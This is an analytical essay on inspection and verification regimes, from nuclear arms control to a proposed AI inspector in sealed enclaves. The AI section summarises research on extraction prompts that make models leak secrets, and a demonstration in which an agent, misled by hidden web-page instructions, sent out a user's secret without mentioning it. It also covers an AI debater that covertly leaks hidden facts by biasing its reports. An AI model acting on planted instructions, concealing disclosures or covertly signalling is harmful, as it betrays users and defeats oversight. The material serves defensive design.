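Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Daley recalls that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

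A hypothetical example shows why seismology could not determine how many inspections were needed. Suppose that 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year, inspectors choose among them at random, and a visit always reveals a test. If one of the 20 is a test, three inspections have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 35 per cent chance. If five are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 60 per cent with three inspections and 92 per cent with seven.

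Whether three visits are enough therefore depends on how many secret tests would matter. Someone who thinks a single test could change the balance of power will find three visits far too few, and may not accept seven. Someone who thinks a useful programme needs several tests might accept three, since a 60 per cent chance of exposure would deter most governments. Scientists can estimate the number of tremors and the chance that a visit finds something, but those estimates don't settle how much risk a country should accept.

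Daley takes this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification. One dispute was over decoupling, a physically possible technique in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that the Soviet Union could easily dig such cavities without leaving other traces, and argued that any chance of evasion was too much. Supporters stressed how difficult this would be and what would happen if the Soviet Union were caught. Both sides used real science, but the science did not determine how much certainty they demanded.

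Coe and Vaynman think accounts like Gallagher's overstate the role of domestic politics. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the other side won't allow inspections thorough enough to satisfy them. That may explain why the Soviet Union would accept only three inspections, but not why the Americans wouldn't go below seven. Earlier American proposals had asked for more, and earthquakes had not become less frequent since then.

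An opponent who can keep raising the standard can defeat any verification scheme, because someone can always imagine another way to cheat. Daley suggests that rivals test verification methods together before they negotiate, and agree in advance which kinds of cheating the methods have to catch. The IAEA's significant quantities and timeliness goals already settle some of these choices for nuclear material. Physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs and how quickly a state could build one, but governments still have to decide what chance of missing a theft they will accept.

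## Do these features carry over from states to communities?

Seals, swabs and random samples work the same way in a village laboratory as in a national one. The terms on which inspectors may use them carry over less easily, because governments won those terms by bargaining. Soviet officials at Votkinsk could hold up the X-ray scans until the Americans changed their procedures. The United States dropped its demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections after its officials considered the risk to their own secret sites. A community of a few thousand people, facing a common authority with an army, has much less to bargain with.

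### What states can do and communities cannot

Inspectors enter a state because its government signed a treaty, and the government can withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state can also stay in and stop cooperating until it gets better terms, as Iran did after the bombing in 2025. Iran International quotes Grossi as saying that his agency had a duty to listen to Iran's concerns. China Daily's *Iran, IAEA agree to resume nuke inspections* (2025) reports that Iran's foreign minister presented the Cairo agreement as respecting Iranian sovereignty. The agreement lasted only ten weeks, but a community that refused to admit inspectors would be unlikely to get any agreement.

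Communities also consent less fully than states do. The founders may sign a common charter, but their children will not have agreed to it. And the charter could not let a community opt out of a ban on lethal pathogens, because the others would most need to inspect any community that wanted to opt out.

States have other defences. The Soviet Union sent its own inspectors to Utah, so each side knew that its inspectors' conduct would affect how the other side's inspectors treated it. States also have security services that can escort inspectors and examine their equipment, while a monastery would have nobody to look for a hidden listening device. Even security services can fail. If the *Washington Post*'s account is right, Iraq's large security apparatus did not stop American technicians from hiding such a device in the inspectors' cameras.

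Each of these defences rests on the strength of the inspected party, so a community would need a written right in its place.

| What protects a state | What a community would need instead |
|---|---|
| It can refuse terms or withdraw | A fixed list of what inspectors may look for, which only the communities together can change |
| It can inspect in return | Access to the common authority's own laboratories and to the inspectorate's files |
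| It can retaliate if inspectors misuse what they learn | A court that can halt an inspection, and compensation for leaks |
| It has counter-intelligence officers | Experts who work for the community at public expense and may take the equipment apart |
| It can reject individual inspectors | The same right, used before anyone has planned a visit |
| It has allies who can block a hostile finding | A hearing before judges whom the inspectorate did not choose |

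A right is weaker than the ability to refuse, because somebody has to enforce it. Kukathas expected the most powerful groups to capture a central court of this kind. The best answer may be that communities too weak to resist alone could do so together. In Alexander's archipelago, the communities fund the central army, so several hundred of them could jointly withhold the money.

The upper limit on monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model also works differently for communities. Between rival states, an agreement fails once inspectors learn enough to help their own side win a war. A common authority could already defeat any single community, so inspections would add little to its military advantage. They would add to its power to govern, because its officials would learn who dissents, what the school teaches and which families want to leave. The authority also does not need the community's agreement,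 so only the rules can stop inspections from growing.

### Fewer places to hide

A community's small size helps inspectors. Iraq spread its secret plants across a large country, and the Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people. A community of 5,000 might have a thousand buildings, one or two power lines and few people to spare for a secret industry. It could not make its own centrifuges, so it would have to buy them from outside suppliers, whom the authority could question instead of searching the community. A member who disliked what she saw could also leave and report it, provided the authority protected her right to do so.

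An industrial weapons programme should therefore be easier to find in a community than in a state, and inspectors could reach the same confidence with less intrusion. The case of the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo partly supports this. It built a plant at its compound near Mount Fuji to make the nerve agent sarin. Neighbours complained of fumes in the summer of 1994, and that autumn police found chemical traces of sarin in the soil nearby. They did not raid the compound until March 1995, two days after members had released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The police had evidence for months but lacked a quick and accepted way to act on it.

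Aum's biological work was much harder to notice. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained of the smell, but nobody identified the cause until years later. The spray did no known harm, apparently because they had used a vaccine strain.

The argument from size is therefore weakest for pathogens, which need only a few rooms and a freezer. A close-knit community may also produce fewer informers than a large bureaucracy. Inspecting ten buildings intrudes little on a country, but in a commune those buildings might include the kitchen, the infirmary and the chapel. Size is not a good reason for a blanket exemption either. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2005 revision of the IAEA's small quantities protocol reduced the number of exemptions.

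### Searches of private property

American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles on property owned by governments that had agreed to the inspections. A ban on a dangerous technology also binds companies, universities and individuals that did not sign the agreement. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian research organisation, used this distinction to oppose inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. It saw few constitutional difficulties in opening the government's own missile sites, but argued that enforcing rules against private parties threatened their right to privacy. A household inside a community is in much the same position as those private parties.

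A clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state hosting a challenge inspection to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties it has regarding property rights or searches and seizures. The protection a building's owner gets therefore depends partly on that country's constitution.

IAEA staff put similar wording into their first draft of the Additional Protocol, for places with no nuclear material. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the argument that followed. Belgium wanted to make a state's duty to report subject to its national laws. The staff replied that this would give a state "carte blanche to legislate in such a way as to neutralize the protocol". Egypt wanted the preamble to mention constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty", and a large majority objected. Spain suggested a strict rule for installations under state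 control and a "best efforts" rule for the rest.

The final text contains no constitutional exception. A state must give access to places with nuclear material. If it cannot give access to certain other places, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means without delay. The preamble adds, at Germany's suggestion, that the agency must respect the rights of individuals.

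The staff's objection is stronger for communities, because they could write their rules to block inspections. A community could forbid outsiders to enter any consecrated building and then consecrate its laboratory. The common charter would therefore have to set the same limits on searches for everyone. Rosenthal and colleagues also note that in most countries, the more the state regulates people's activities, the less privacy they can expect. On that principle, somebody who registers a laboratory for dangerous microbes would accept regular visits, but inspectors could enter her neighbour's bedroom only if they had evidence against the neighbour.

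American law gives a more detailed model. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, officials who want to take IAEA inspectors into a private site must normally ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant, but it must justify the choice of site in one of two ways. It can show probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that a declaration is wrong and that the site contains evidence of this, or it can show that the site was chosen under a reasonable general plan with neutral criteria.

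Random sampling depends on the second ground. An inspector with no suspicion can still enter lawfully, because she is following a plan rather than choosing the site herself. If a court approved the plan in advance and the inspectorate drew lots in public, an official with a grudge could not keep sending inspectors to the same commune.

The owner also has a right to written notice, which under the U.S. Code must state the purpose of the visit, the basis for selecting the site, the planned activities and times, and the inspectors' names. Inspectors may not examine prices, sales, personnel files, patents or research data unless the protocol requires it. A person who wilfully obstructs an authorised visit risks a fine of up to $25,000 for each day, but can first demand a hearing before an administrative judge.

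These protections have gaps. The judge normally hears only the government's side, and must issue the warrant promptly once the government has sworn to a list of required points. When the IAEA gives two hours' notice or less, officials may enter without consent or a warrant, to the extent that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches allows. The usual justification for inspecting businesses without a full warrant is an exception that American courts allow for heavily regulated industries, if the rules sufficiently restrict inspectors' discretion. Some critics reject even this exception, and testimony published by the Cato Institute calls it "pernicious to the core".

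The law is stricter for a chemical challenge inspection. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* found the proposed system constitutional because, outside emergencies, officials would need consent or a warrant. But the treaty sets no standard for how strong the accusing state's information must be, although it requires that state to give the information behind its suspicion. A judge could therefore refuse a warrant for an inspection that the treaty obliges the United States to allow. A common authority would also have to decide how much evidence to require before a search. It would miss laboratories that leave few traces if it always required strong evidence, but accepting a bare accusation would let any community have a rival searched.

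The American government kept a stronger protection for itself. Title 22 also lets the president refuse a chemical inspection of any facility in the country if the inspection might threaten national security, though the treaty gives states no such right. Communities would be in the position of a factory owner, who has no veto and must rely on a judge.

### Inspectors who check other inspectors

European companies that handle uranium may be the closest existing parallel to communities under a common authority. Since 1958 such companies have answered to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), whose inspectors work for the European Commission. They cannot withdraw from the Euratom treaty or inspect the Commission in return.

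The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives inspectors access "at all times" to places, data and people connected with nuclear material, as far as their task requires. If somebody opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president decides within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and submit the order to the court afterwards. Penalties start with a warning and rise to the loss of benefits, then up to four months under outside management, and finally the removal of nuclear material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the court orders otherwise.

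In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026), Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, lists eight decisions to impose penalties, all made between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings. In the eighth, the Commission put a German company, ANF, under outside management. So few penalties may mean that companies obey, or that the Commission is lenient. A court can settle a dispute between a company and the Commission, but not one between a state and the IAEA. The IAEA's agreements with states provide for arbitration, which nobody has used. States can manage without a court because they have other ways to defend themselves, but for a company or a community the court is the main defence.

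Euratom also has an exemption for the strong. Its inspectors may not follow material that a state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment, so they cannot inspect France's weapons. A common authority might want the same exemption for laboratories that study pathogens to defend against them. Those laboratories would have the skills and samples that the ban was meant to control, so communities would have good reason to insist on inspecting them.

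The IAEA checks Euratom's work. At first it often sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, to watch Euratom's inspectors. At the most sensitive plants the two worked in joint teams, which in practice duplicated the work. In 1992 they adopted "one job, one person". One inspector carries out each task, both organisations use the result after quality checks, and each draws its own conclusion. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, Euratom does not routinely take environmental samples to look for undeclared activities. The IAEA has wider powers to do this under the Additional Protocol.

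Argentina and Brazil, each worried by the other's nuclear programme, set up their inspection system themselves. They agreed on reciprocal inspections in a declaration of November 1990, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the following year they created a joint agency, ABACC, whose inspectors from each country check plants in the other. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, counts more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections, with 75 facilities under safeguards. The IAEA takes part in most inspections but reaches its own conclusions.

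Marzo, who favours regional systems, complains that the IAEA has never seriously considered how to use their findings and has not published a standard for judging whether a regional system is effective. The countries under Euratom and ABACC accounted for about 37 per cent of the IAEA's safeguards spending in 2023. Some of that reflects how many nuclear plants they have, but regional inspections have clearly not made the IAEA's own inspections cheap.

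Two neighbours may also convince each other that they are complying before they convince everyone else. Brazil has argued that mutual inspection with Argentina provides extra assurance, the Arms Control Association reported in 2012, but at that time neither country had signed an additional protocol with the IAEA. The IAEA reported that its director general, Rafael Grossi, was still encouraging both to conclude one when ABACC, their joint inspection agency, marked its thirtieth anniversary.

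A federation of communities could copy this arrangement. Communities would inspect one another's declared laboratories, and the common authority would recheck a sample of them and look for undeclared laboratories. The detailed files could stay with the peer inspectors, so anyone who took control of the authority would get less information. Because peer inspectors live in communities, they may recognize what is normal in one, such as a locked room in a convent. The communities would also have their own trained inspectors, who could tell when the authority was overstepping.

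Peers can have bad motives, though. A neighbour may want a community's land or converts, and would learn a good deal about both from an inspection. Friendly communities may overlook each other's violations. When two communities inspect each other, each has a reason to behave well when visiting because its own turn will come, but this may also make it too lenient. If they inspect in a ring, with A inspecting B, B inspecting C and so on, both the temptation to be lenient and the reason to behave well largely disappear.

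Assigning inspectors by lot helps prevent collusion because cheating communities cannot choose each other. If ten communities in a thousand are cheating, each has less than a 1 per cent chance of drawing another cheat. The authority could also repeat one in ten visits, chosen at random. A peer group that filed ten false reports would then have a 65 per cent chance of having at least one of those visits repeated, though a repeat visit can still miss a violation that the first report hid.

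### A constructed example: 1,000 communities

The example below and all its numbers are invented. A thousand communities share a ban on making pathogens that could cause a deadly epidemic. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so their inspection scheme borrows from the nuclear and chemical regimes. The scheme does not cover abuse, which leaves different traces.

1. Each community declares every laboratory that can handle dangerous microbes, what it stores and who runs it. Suppose 200 communities declare one and 800 declare none.
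2. Firms that sell key equipment, such as large fermenters and machines for making DNA, report their buyers to the inspectorate. A buyer with no declared laboratory has something to explain.
3. In each round, lots decide which communities receive a visit, including some that declared nothing. Inspectors compare the laboratory with its declaration and take swabs.
4. If something does not fit, the inspectorate raises an alarm and asks for an explanation. If the answer is inadequate, inspectors obtain a warrant and enter under managed access.

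Random visits would achieve little alone. Suppose that ten communities are cheating and inspectors visit 50 of the thousand in a round. The inspectors have only about a 40 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten, and each cheating community has a 5 per cent chance of being visited. If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating, a risk of being caught above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. To create that risk through random visits, inspectors would have to visit more than 200 communities a round and detect every violation there. They would therefore have to rely heavily on the purchase reports to decide where to go. Those reports would not reveal equipment that a community built itself, bought second-hand or already owned when the ban began.

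Suppose even so that the whole system works very well. In each round it raises an alarm about 95 per cent of the cheats and only 1 per cent of the honest communities:

*true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5*

*false alarms = 990 × 0.01 = 9.9*

An alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true, because honest communities outnumber cheats by 99 to one and even a tiny error rate among them produces about as many alarms as the cheats do. As the ban succeeds and fewer communities cheat, a larger share of alarms are false. If only one community cheats, the system produces about one true alarm and ten false ones.

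Honest communities can trigger alarms in ordinary ways. A brewery might buy a large fermenter, or a swab from a farm might pick up anthrax that occurs naturally in the soil. If the authority punished every community that triggered an alarm, it would punish about ten innocent ones in each round. Over ten rounds, an honest community would have a nearly 10 per cent chance of being punished at least once, assuming that errors in different rounds are independent.

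Clarification works as a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, it leaves about nine cheats and 0.1 honest communities under suspicion, so about 99 per cent of the remaining suspects are guilty. Independent errors are hard to achieve, because whatever made an honest laboratory look suspicious the first time may do so again. If clarification cleared only half of the honest communities, five would remain alongside the nine cheats, and more than a third of the suspects would be innocent. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence. After a suspicious purchase, for example, inspectors would learn more from looking at the fermenter and sampling its contents than from searching the sales records again.

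The IAEA must give a state the chance to explain an inconsistency before drawing a conclusion from it. A government would struggle to hide a reactor while it writes its reply, but a laboratory can sterilise a culture within hours. The five days that a host can take before a chemical challenge inspection would therefore be far too long for a laboratory.

The authority would need a temporary measure that takes effect on the day of the alarm. Without one, officials facing roughly even odds of a lethal pathogen would be tempted to close the laboratory for good. Inspectors could seal the freezers and equipment, record what leaves the building, and ask suppliers to hold their deliveries. A judge would review the seals within three days, as the European court does for a contested Euratom inspection. The authority should compensate an innocent community for the few days' work it would lose.

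Same-day sealing is also the power in this scheme that officials could most easily abuse. A hostile inspector could close a community's clinic every few months without ever accusing it of anything. The court should therefore see how often each inspector raises alarms, how often those alarms prove false and which communities they affect. If false alarms fall mainly on communities with unpopular beliefs, the cause may be the inspectors' judgement or a test that flags unfamiliar habits as suspicious.

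Some honest communities will fail to clear themselves, perhaps because their only microbiologist has died or their rule forbids members to speak to outsiders. To an inspector, their silence would look the same as a cheating community's. If 5 per cent of those that trigger a false alarm cannot settle the suspicion, and no cheating community can, the unresolved cases in two rounds will include about 19 cheating communities and one innocent one. Those odds justify a thorough search, but the authority should have to prove its case at a hearing before it imposes a lasting penalty.

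## Could an AI inspector examine everything and report only a verdict?

Even a careful scheme for a thousand communities sends people into clinics and chapels, and they remember what they see. A rule can forbid inspectors to repeat a secret, but it can't make them forget it. A community might let an AI read every record it keeps if the AI could report only one permitted answer, such as "no violation found", and its operators then erased it along with everything it had learned.

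Coe and Vaynman proved that two rivals can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal only whether a party is complying. The pass-or-fail detectors for warheads come close to revealing only that, but engineers can build one only where a violation has a physical signature, such as a ratio of isotopes. No detector can tell whether a brewery is a cover for growing anthrax. That takes an inspector who can read the invoices, study the floor plan and compare them with what breweries normally buy, and an AI can do this.

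### From structured transparency to a sealed model

In 2020 Trask, Garfinkel and co-authors described the general aim under the name "structured transparency": people should be able to use information for one agreed purpose and no other. They split the aim into five requirements:

- Input privacy: whoever processes the information does not see it.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the answer to the information.
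- Input verification: the information is genuine.
- Output verification: the answer came from the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the arrangement alone.

Cryptographers could already meet several of these requirements for calculations they could write out exactly. For the rest, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposed a "Trusted Capable Model Environment", in which an AI model acts as an intermediary that both sides trust. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a firm stores private user data unsafely. The firm and the regulator agree on a model and a question. The model reads the firm's code and database, and can output only YES or NO.

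Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, later built a system of this kind and worked out the proofs it needs. Combining the two papers, an inspection of a community's laboratory might go like this:

1. The community and the common authority examine the model. They agree on the question, the records it will read and the permitted answers.
2. Technicians load the model into a secure enclave, which is hardware that isolates a computation and can prove to outsiders which program ran.
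3. The community sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave replies with *signature(hash of the program, random number)*, using a key that the manufacturer's certificates vouch for. The hash identifies the program, and the random number shows that the proof is new.
4. The community sends its records in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The model reads the records. A separate, simpler program blocks any output except the permitted answers.
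6. The enclave signs a statement linking the program, a hash of the records and the answer.
7. The enclave wipes its memory, and the operators cut the power.

Step 7 is hard to prove. The signature shows that a program with a deletion step ran on a sealed machine, but not that nobody copied the data by some other route. Shumailov and colleagues also noted in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing stayed in memory, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between jobs. They imagine a better chip that holds a single published model and has no permanent memory. Inspectors could X-ray it, compare it with the blueprints and keep it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

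Step 1 creates a different problem. A community that has its own copy of the model can disguise its purchase records in many ways, find a version that gets the answer NO, and submit it. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason why a published model may be a poor choice. The two sides could instead approve several models and draw one by lot on the day of the inspection, or let the community's experts test the model in a guarded room without taking a copy away.

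The model also has to be right. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, to check whether a colouring of a network gave neighbouring points different colours, and it was correct only 35 per cent of the time. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to current ones. But the model did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring, and that finding is still useful. An AI inspector could write programs to check stock lists and dates, and use its own judgement only for questions that no program can answer.

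### A working version and its leaks

Duddu and He ran three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on an Nvidia H100 in its confidential mode. This mode creates an enclave that hides data from the computer's owner, but a model can still reveal a secret in its answer, so they added two defences. They trained each model to withhold marked secrets even while an attacker tampered with its internal activity. A second AI then read every answer and rewrote any that seemed to reveal a secret.

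The models answered questions about a private document, found the categories that several private lists shared, and searched a private database. Duddu and He attacked the models with prompts designed to extract secrets and indirect requests to describe or spell them out. The table shows the share of answers that revealed a secret, as a range across the three models.

| Task | Attack | No defences | Both defences |
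|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | Extraction prompts | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| | Indirect requests | 49–66% | 2–5% |
| Categories shared by private lists | Extraction prompts | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| | Indirect requests | 15–64% | 3–4% |
| Database search | Extraction prompts | 80–100% | 0–3% |
| | Indirect requests | 67–100% | 1–5% |

Without the second AI, the special training sometimes increased leaks. In the database task, it raised one model's leaks under indirect requests from 67 to 89 per cent. With both defences, the models' scores on general-knowledge tests fell by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points, and one model became clearly worse at finding shared categories. Answering a question about a document took two or three seconds, checking the answer took nearly nine more, and rewriting it took another 29. This is still much faster than purely cryptographic methods, which can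 take about five minutes to produce a single word or part of a word.

Someone watching the machine from outside could learn things without reading any answer. Long answers take longer to produce, so the timing gives clues to the content. Duddu and He padded the answers so that they all took the same time. An ordinary database search opens only the relevant records, and an observer who saw which ones it opened could pick out a relevant record 63 per cent of the time. When the model read the whole database in a fixed order, the figure fell to 5 per cent. But the work grows with the size of the database, and Duddu and He think more than 100,000 records would be impractical.

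The low leak rates are probably underestimates. The researchers counted as leaks only secrets marked by an automatic tool, which looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. A sentence revealing that the abbot has lost his faith might have passed unnoticed. Qwen3-8B both screened the answers and judged whether a secret had leaked in disguised form, so a disguise that got past the screening could also get past the judging. Even a low leak rate is a risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 95 per cent.

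These models answered in sentences. An inspector limited to YES or NO could not state anyone's address, which is a good reason to accept the cruder output.

### Why forgetting makes disclosure rational

Economists have long studied a similar problem. An inventor must show an investor her idea to get paid, but once he has seen it he can use it without paying. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an enclave as a solution. Each sends an AI agent into the enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the two agents bargain. The enclave releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes the whole conversation if they don't.

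Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor can steal whatever he sees, the inventor shows him nothing and makes 40. In the enclave he can't steal it, so she reveals everything and the two split the extra 60 equally. She ends up with 70 and he gains 30. Stephenson and colleagues show that full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by acting differently.

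The result holds only for secrets worth less than a certain amount. Enclaves can be broken, and the temptation to break them grows with the value of what they hold. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that several of them would have to collude to steal it. The maximum value this can protect depends on how many must collude, how likely they are to be caught and what they would then lose. An inventor whose idea is worth more than that should reveal only part of it.

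Communities fit this model imperfectly. A list of people who have stopped attending prayers is almost useless to a thief but useful to an official who wants to put pressure on the community, and that official may also control the penalties. Unlike the inventor, a community with a hidden laboratory gains nothing by revealing it. Enforced forgetting therefore gives only honest communities a reason to accept inspection, which, as with managed access, makes a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

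The party that forgets can benefit too. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that the person has taken it. In one example, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days and knows only that the most he would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If she remembers the first day, she will raise the price if he bought, so he holds back, and she earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If she is sure to forget, he has no reason to hold back, and she earns an average of 0.5. A common authority could be in the shopkeeper's position, because communities that expect it to remember everything will hide more from it.

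Schlegel and Sun also imagine two generals who inspect each other's bases, agree on how a war would end, and then forget what they saw. A general who then finds that he has conceded a province can still infer that the enemy was strong. Similarly, an inspector's verdict still contains information about what it inspected after its memory is erased.

AI agents may not understand the protection they have. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor in such a negotiation. They used ten different inventions and ran each combination of model and invention five times in four situations. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

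| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and the proof passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the proof failed | 0.091 |

A bare claim of security made the agents more talkative, and a valid proof added almost nothing on average, though the models differed widely. When the proof passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by 0.403, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. A failed proof made all ten models more guarded. The researchers simulated both the enclave and the proofs, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, a community should not let its own AI agent decide whether an enclave is safe. An ordinary program can check the signature and withhold the records if the check fails.

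### What cannot be proved without a trusted source

Zero-knowledge proofs, the idea behind the bubble-detector test for warheads, might let the authority check the result mathematically, without the enclave. They work well when everything relevant is already in a file, but an inspection also depends on facts outside the file, such as what a laboratory finds on a swab.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied calculations that consult an outside source of this kind, which computer scientists call an oracle. They proved that no method can verify all such calculations in zero knowledge. This holds even if the checker is allowed to work much longer than the original calculation took, and even if privacy means only that the checker cannot recover a complete secret that would pass the test.

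Their proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones, which both sides can consult. Each row has a name, and the prover claims to know the name of a row that contains only zeros. The name is the secret. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cheat picks any row, pretends that it is all zeros, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would.
2. A checker who never looks at that row sees nothing that differs from the honest case, and so accepts a false claim.
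3. A reliable checker must therefore look at the row.
4. To look it up, the checker has to know its name, which is the secret.

In their example from the drug industry, a company claims that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test. A buyer can confirm this by running the test, but needs the molecule to do so.

The theorem concerns a worst case. It assumes a source whose answers are random, so one answer doesn't help predict another, and it shows that some calculations of this type cannot be verified privately. Many real inspections may be easier, but a designer cannot count on having a method that works for every question the authority might ask.

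Chiesa and colleagues also proved that a modest change removes the obstacle. If the outside source digitally signs each answer, a prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds a full set of signed answers supporting its claim. This works for every calculation of this type, as long as nobody can forge the signatures or find two inputs with the same hash. In an inspection, the laboratory would sign its results, and the community would prove that they support a verdict of "no violation" without showing them to the authority. The authority would still have to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and keep its signing key secret, and the laboratory would see whatever it tests.

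### True answers that give away too much

An authority that cannot follow a superhuman inspector's reasoning might have two AIs argue about the verdict in front of a weaker judge, a method known as debate. Chiesa and colleagues showed that their impossibility result also covers debate. If both AIs know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, its opponent and the judge can pool what they learn, which makes them equivalent to a single checker.

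A debater can also leak information while winning honestly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. It can choose evidence that also makes the judge suspect neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

They analyse a formal debate in which one AI reports a probability at each step of a long calculation and the other may challenge it. The first AI knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. It shifts every report slightly upwards if the answer is yes and downwards if it is no. Let *Δ* be the size of the shift and *T* the number of steps, and let *d* measure how easily small errors change the final result. If *Δ* is below 1/(16*d*), the AI's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the true calculation would give. The information it leaks is at least proportional to

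*h × min(1, Δ²T)*

where *h* is how uncertain the judge was about the hidden fact to begin with. This assumes an honest opponent, a judge who starts out uncertain enough, and a calculation in which every step could go either way, with a probability between 1 and 99 per cent.

The leak is slow because *d* is at least 150 in this protocol. A shift must therefore be smaller than 1 in 2,400 to go undetected, and *Δ²T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so that figure is only a rough guide. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a steady drift over the last *W* steps as well as a single bad report. An AI that shifts its reports by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins less than 1 per cent of the time, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent. A longer window catches smaller shifts but gives the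 judge more to check. The guarantee covers only this way of leaking.

Simple verdicts can leak information much faster if someone is free to choose the questions. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 questions can reveal up to 1,000 bits. To get that much, the questioner must choose each question so that yes and no are equally likely given the earlier answers. Thirteen such questions can pick out one person in a community of 5,000, because thirteen answers can come out in 2¹³, or 8,192, different ways. The first question might be "Is the person who wrote to the newspaper in the first half of the register?" The answer gives away little by itself, but twelve more questions that each halve the remaining list can identify the writer.

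Routine questions reveal far less. If a fixed question about pathogens gets the answer "no violation" 99 times in 100, each answer carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, or about 81 bits over 1,000 answers. The best protection is therefore to fix the question in advance and limit how often the authority may ask it. The inputs must be limited too. If the authority supplies a list of suspicious buyers for the model to compare with the records, it can ask about anyone by changing the list without changing the wording of the question.

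The community also needs its own record of what has left the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which nothing derived from a user's data can go out until a log has recorded its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. The user can read the log and check that it is the one the enclave writes to. In a demonstration, an AI agent was tricked by hidden instructions on a web page into sending out a user's secret. The log recorded the disclosure, which the agent's reply to the user did not mention. Logging slowed the agent's tasks by about 0.5 per cent.

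A log of this kind would let a community count the answers it has given and complain to a court when the questions start to go beyond the inspection's purpose. But it would reveal a leak only afterwards. Shiina and colleagues also assume that a provider will avoid misconduct that users could see in the log. That assumption is less safe for an authority that its communities cannot leave.

### Chips, keys and codes

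All of this depends on the hardware. An attacker who cannot read an enclave's memory may still learn secrets from the enclave's timing, power use or radio emissions. Shumailov and colleagues expect such attacks to work on their design, and Duddu and He do not test for them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that an AI trusted by both sides could check complex claims without leaking secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably. They also warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) repeats the warning in *Summary*, a 2026 update.

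As an attacker, a common authority with an army is closer to a state than to an ordinary hacker. It could try to read the records if the machine is in its building, and the community could try to forge the verdict if the machine is in the community's. Both would have to guard the machine or agree on a third location. Both would also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who obtains its signing keys can make a fake enclave look genuine. Running the same check on machines from two manufacturers would make the verdict harder to forge, but the records could then leak from either machine.

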